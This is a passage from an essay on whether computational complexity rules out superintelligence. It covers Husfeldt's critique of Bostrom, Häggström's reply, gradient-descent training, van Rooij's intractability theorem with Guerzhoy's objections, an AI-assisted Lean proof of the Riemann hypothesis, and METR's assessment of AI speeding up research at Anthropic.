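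In the comments under Häggström's post, Husfeldt answered that he had never claimed that brain simulation takes exponential time or that it was feasible. He said he had picked the passage as the most blatant sign that Bostrom cared little about scaling. He then gave a rough calculation to show that the amount of computation could be far below exponential and still be too large. He took a brain of 10⁹ neurons and assumed that the work grows with the square of that number, as it would if every neuron could affect every other. One update of the brain then takes 10¹⁸ operations. At 100 updates a second, simulating Einstein's brain would need 10¹¹ computers that each perform a billion operations a second.

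A commenter objected that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, so an update needs about 1,000 operations per neuron, which cuts the requirement by a factor of a million. Husfeldt agreed that he had no particular reason to assume quadratic growth. But Husfeldt's count of neurons was low. Another commenter gave about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections for the human brain.

| Assumption | Operations per second | Computers needed |
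|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ neurons, all pairs interact | 10²⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁹ neurons, 1,000 connections each | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵ |
| 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections each | 10¹⁶ | 10⁷ |

The K computer could already perform the required 10¹⁶ operations per second, equivalent to ten million ordinary computers, in 2012. The weak point of the estimate is the assumption that each connection takes one operation per update. According to Shulman and Bostrom, a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as that. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons would therefore take anywhere from a hundredth of a K computer to more than 100,000 K computers. Neuroscientists will have to determine which level of detail is enough, and complexity theory cannot help with that.

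Husfeldt stressed that nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does, and he suspected that his simulated Einstein might only drool. Even a perfect copy would be no cleverer than the original. He wondered how much faster the copy would have to run to come close to a superintelligence, and whether one Einstein at ten times the speed would be better than ten Einsteins. Emulation could supply a human-level program without searching the library, but anyone who wanted a superintelligence would still have to improve that program.

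A search might also be necessary before the copy could run. Another commenter pointed out that a scan might show which neurons are connected but not how strongly. Someone would then have to choose the strengths, much as engineers do when they train an artificial neural network. Finding the best strengths can be computationally hard in the worst case, but engineers now routinely train very large networks without finding them.

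## How the review was answered, and what later AI systems show

The only known published reply to Husfeldt's review is Häggström's blog post of April 2015, which drew 22 comments, some of them from Husfeldt. Häggström already sided with Bostrom, and his *Superintelligence review* (2014) had called the book "terribly important". But he thought that Husfeldt, unlike nearly every other critic of Bostrom, had read the book carefully, attacked no straw man and committed no obvious fallacy. He said he would debunk the criticisms made by six others, including Steven Pinker, John Searle and Rodney Brooks, in his forthcoming book *Here Be Dragons*.

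### Structure in the library

Häggström accepts Husfeldt's arithmetic but replies that blind search is the only option if the library has no structure, and that in that case nobody could write useful programs either.

Knowing some of a program's structure can greatly shorten the search for it, as the "Hello, world!" program shows. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second would take 9 × 10³¹ years to try every string of 23 characters. If the searcher knows where Lisp puts its brackets and quotation marks, and has a list of 1,000 common words and punctuation marks, only five choices remain: *print*, *Hello*, a comma, *world* and an exclamation mark. That makes 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, combinations, which the same computer would try in 12 days.

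Programmers do much better still, because they know what each part of a program is for and can test the parts separately. Husfeldt allows for such parts in his library, noting in a footnote that one volume may call on others as subroutines, as modern software does. But he writes that nobody has labelled the shelves or put up useful landmarks and maps, which is hard to reconcile with the existence of programming manuals.

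Häggström compares the argument from size with one that William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, made in his book *No Free Lunch*. Dembski argued that Darwinian evolution could not have found complex organisms among all the possible ones. According to Häggström, Dembski hid in the mathematics an assumption that the space of possible organisms has no structure. The "no free lunch" theorems concern search and learning when nothing is known about the problem. If every arrangement of hills and valleys is equally likely, a climber cannot predict the height of one spot from the height of the next, and no route to the top is better than another on average. Real landscapes have slopes, so the height of one spot helps predict the height of the next. Häggström stresses that Husfeldt, "unlike Dembski, is an honest thinker", who openly admits that there may be better methods than exhaustive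 search.

Evolution is one such method, and Häggström thinks people could imitate it. They can also use their own intelligence to make what he calls "clever macro-moves", large deliberate leaps that evolution cannot make because it proceeds through small mutations. He agrees that P probably differs from NP but doesn't see why that matters much, since people do many wonderful things without fast methods for the hardest problems in NP. He saw a good chance ("or risk!") of superintelligence before the end of the century, and perhaps a lot sooner.

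His objection defeats any argument based only on the size of the library, but it does not show that the library's structure extends as far as a superintelligence. Programmers can write useful programs because they understand the task, but nobody understood how Einstein thought. Häggström attributed the remaining disagreement to intuition, and in 2015 neither man had much else to base his view on.

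Two comments under the post went beyond what either man had argued. One reader answered Husfeldt's remark that machine learning was "an unlikely pathway" by saying that researchers were moving to it from symbolic AI precisely because it worked better. Another replied that machine learning was still far from real AI. Both were right in 2015, but the first comment was the better guide to the future, since a method's continued improvement is at least some evidence that it could lead to real AI.

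In the other comment, about mathematics, the commenter suggested that reasoning is universal in the way that computers are. Any computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Similarly, only experts can read some research papers, but in principle anyone can follow any result that mathematicians have established. The commenter doubted that a superintelligence could know a truth about whole numbers that it couldn't explain in human terms. If reasoning is universal, a rather short program might contain the core of mathematical reasoning, and engineers could add abilities to it until they reached a monster. The commenter thought mathematical reasoning would be enough for an intelligence explosion, because writing and analysing programs is mathematical work.

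The inference from universality to a short program is weak, because following a proof requires much less than finding one. A short program that can check any proof may be useless at finding them.

### Following a gradient

In the English version of his review, Husfeldt calls evolution's path "some gradient". In mathematics, a gradient is a list of slopes, and the machine learning he thought unpromising mostly works by following one.

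A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on some examples and measures how wrong the answers are. For each weight, it then works out the slope, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Finally it moves every weight a little way downhill:

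new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Then it repeats the process with more examples.

The smallest case has one weight, w, which multiplies the input. Suppose the input 2 should give the output 6. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4(2w − 6). If training starts at w = 1, the slope is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8.

| Steps taken | w | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
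| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 5.98 | 0.0006 |

This method also works when there are far too many weights to try every setting. If a network has a million weights and each can take only ten values, there are 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible settings. The computer can find all million slopes in a single backward pass through the network, using a few times the computation needed to run it once. A million steps of training therefore take about as much computation as a few million runs.

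This is possible because a small change to a weight usually changes the output only slightly, whereas a Lisp program fails if a single bracket is missing. Partial success also counts when a language model learns to predict text. Raising the probability of the correct next word from 1% to 2% is scored as an improvement, though the model will still usually guess wrong.

One reader who defended Husfeldt in a comment on Häggström's post wrote that if it isn't obvious how to find something without a nearly exhaustive search, the problem is usually at least NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard, but engineers don't need the best ones. Training can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist, but the weights it finds have been good enough for many tasks.

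However, training needs a measure of error, and nobody has one for good sense or scientific creativity, which are both part of Husfeldt's description of superintelligence. Engineers use substitutes, such as how well a model predicts text or whether its answer passes a test, but a model may improve on the substitute without getting closer to what they want.

### A theorem about learning from people

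Husfeldt admitted that he could not define the problem whose hardness he was betting on. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and five co-authors defined such a problem in "Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science". They concluded that creating systems with human-like cognition "is intrinsically computationally intractable", which is the kind of result Husfeldt lacked. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their theorem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* and explains why he thinks it falls short.

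Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves appropriately in such situations. The program only has to do slightly better than random choice, and the engineer's method may fail most of the time. The margin and the chance of success may even shrink as the situations become more complicated, though no faster than an inverse power of their size n (1/n³, for instance). If even this were impossible in a reasonable time, building a convincing imitation of a person would be hopeless.

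The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples with yes-or-no answers, and the task is to decide whether some short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast method for the engineer's problem would also solve this one, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program did noticeably better than chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be intractable (assuming, roughly, that P ≠ NP), so van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that the engineer has no fast method.

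Guerzhoy mainly objects that the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns from every such source, while an AI developer needs one that learns from human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly regular: chess players obey the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes that people respond to have the structure of natural images. Some sources defeat every fast learner, such as one that scrambles each input with a cryptographic function, but van Rooij and her colleagues do not show that human behaviour is such a source.

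He supports this with a reductio. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same argument would show that sorting images into bright and dark is impossible to learn. But a program can do this by averaging the brightness of the pixels and comparing the result with a threshold. Husfeldt's appeal to P ≠ NP has the same gap, since a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. For instance, 3-SAT becomes easy if each condition offers two alternatives instead of three.

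A defender of the theorem could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling kind. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads. With pen and paper, they might encrypt messages with a secret key, and neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the results without the key. The machine's failure would therefore not make it less human-like.

Guerzhoy also points out that real learning systems have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, the networks that first did well at recognising photographs had a design suited to natural images. A good bias can make learning practical where blind search would be hopeless, which is similar to Häggström's point about structure. Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that human-like AI is achievable, and he allows that people may never find the right biases.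 Even a repaired theorem would only partly support Husfeldt, because a machine could be dangerously capable without behaving like a person.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Husfeldt's simulated Einstein, when told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, would presumably fail, because Einstein never proved it.

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it by supposing that each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities predicts how many primes there are up to n, and the hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than √n. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the prediction is about 130 too high.

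On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

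Husfeldt had computed that a blind search running for the age of the universe would not get past 13 characters. Even if the lines in Alpöge's file averaged only ten characters, the number of possible files of that length would have more than 350 million digits. Alpöge and Claude found a valid one because they did not search exhaustively.

Their account of the work resembles Häggström's macro-moves. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. An older proof of a related result relied on a device with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. He and Claude tried to imitate the device with a chain of other mathematical objects, and Claude proposed how long the chain should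 be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that points called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that these points lie less than 1/2 away from the line. According to Aaronson, AI had proved that they lie at most 3/8 away before the full proof appeared.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that many people wrongly credited AI alone. He emphasises that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months and says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have managed without that guidance. This is a good reason not to call Claude a superintelligence, but it doesn't help Husfeldt much, because he asked whether people could find the monster, and people were always going to take part in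 the search.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check with certainty whether a proof is correct. Few of the activities in Husfeldt's definition of superintelligence have such a test. People may also not understand a correct proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version runs to 60,000 pages (Alpöge had first said 250,000, as a joke) and that Alpöge suspects most of the proof is unnecessary. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. The commenter who thought reasoning was universal may still be right that people can follow such an explanation in principle, but its length makes that very hard in practice.

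Few people expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz notes that just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one around 2035, and as recently as July they expected it in the 2040s, though many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date. That should lower confidence in anyone's judgment of how hard a search will be, including Husfeldt's judgment that machine learning was an unlikely pathway. He may still be right that it will not lead to a superintelligence, but it has gone much further than his remark suggested, without the models of cognition he thought were missing.

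### When the searchers improve

Yudkowsky responded to the proof by arguing that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Husfeldt's search argument leaves out the possibility that the searchers improve while they search.

By late 2026 there was some evidence that this was happening. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been working at 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

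These numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

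Even a firm figure of two would not show that an intelligence explosion has begun, since later improvements may take much more work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work.
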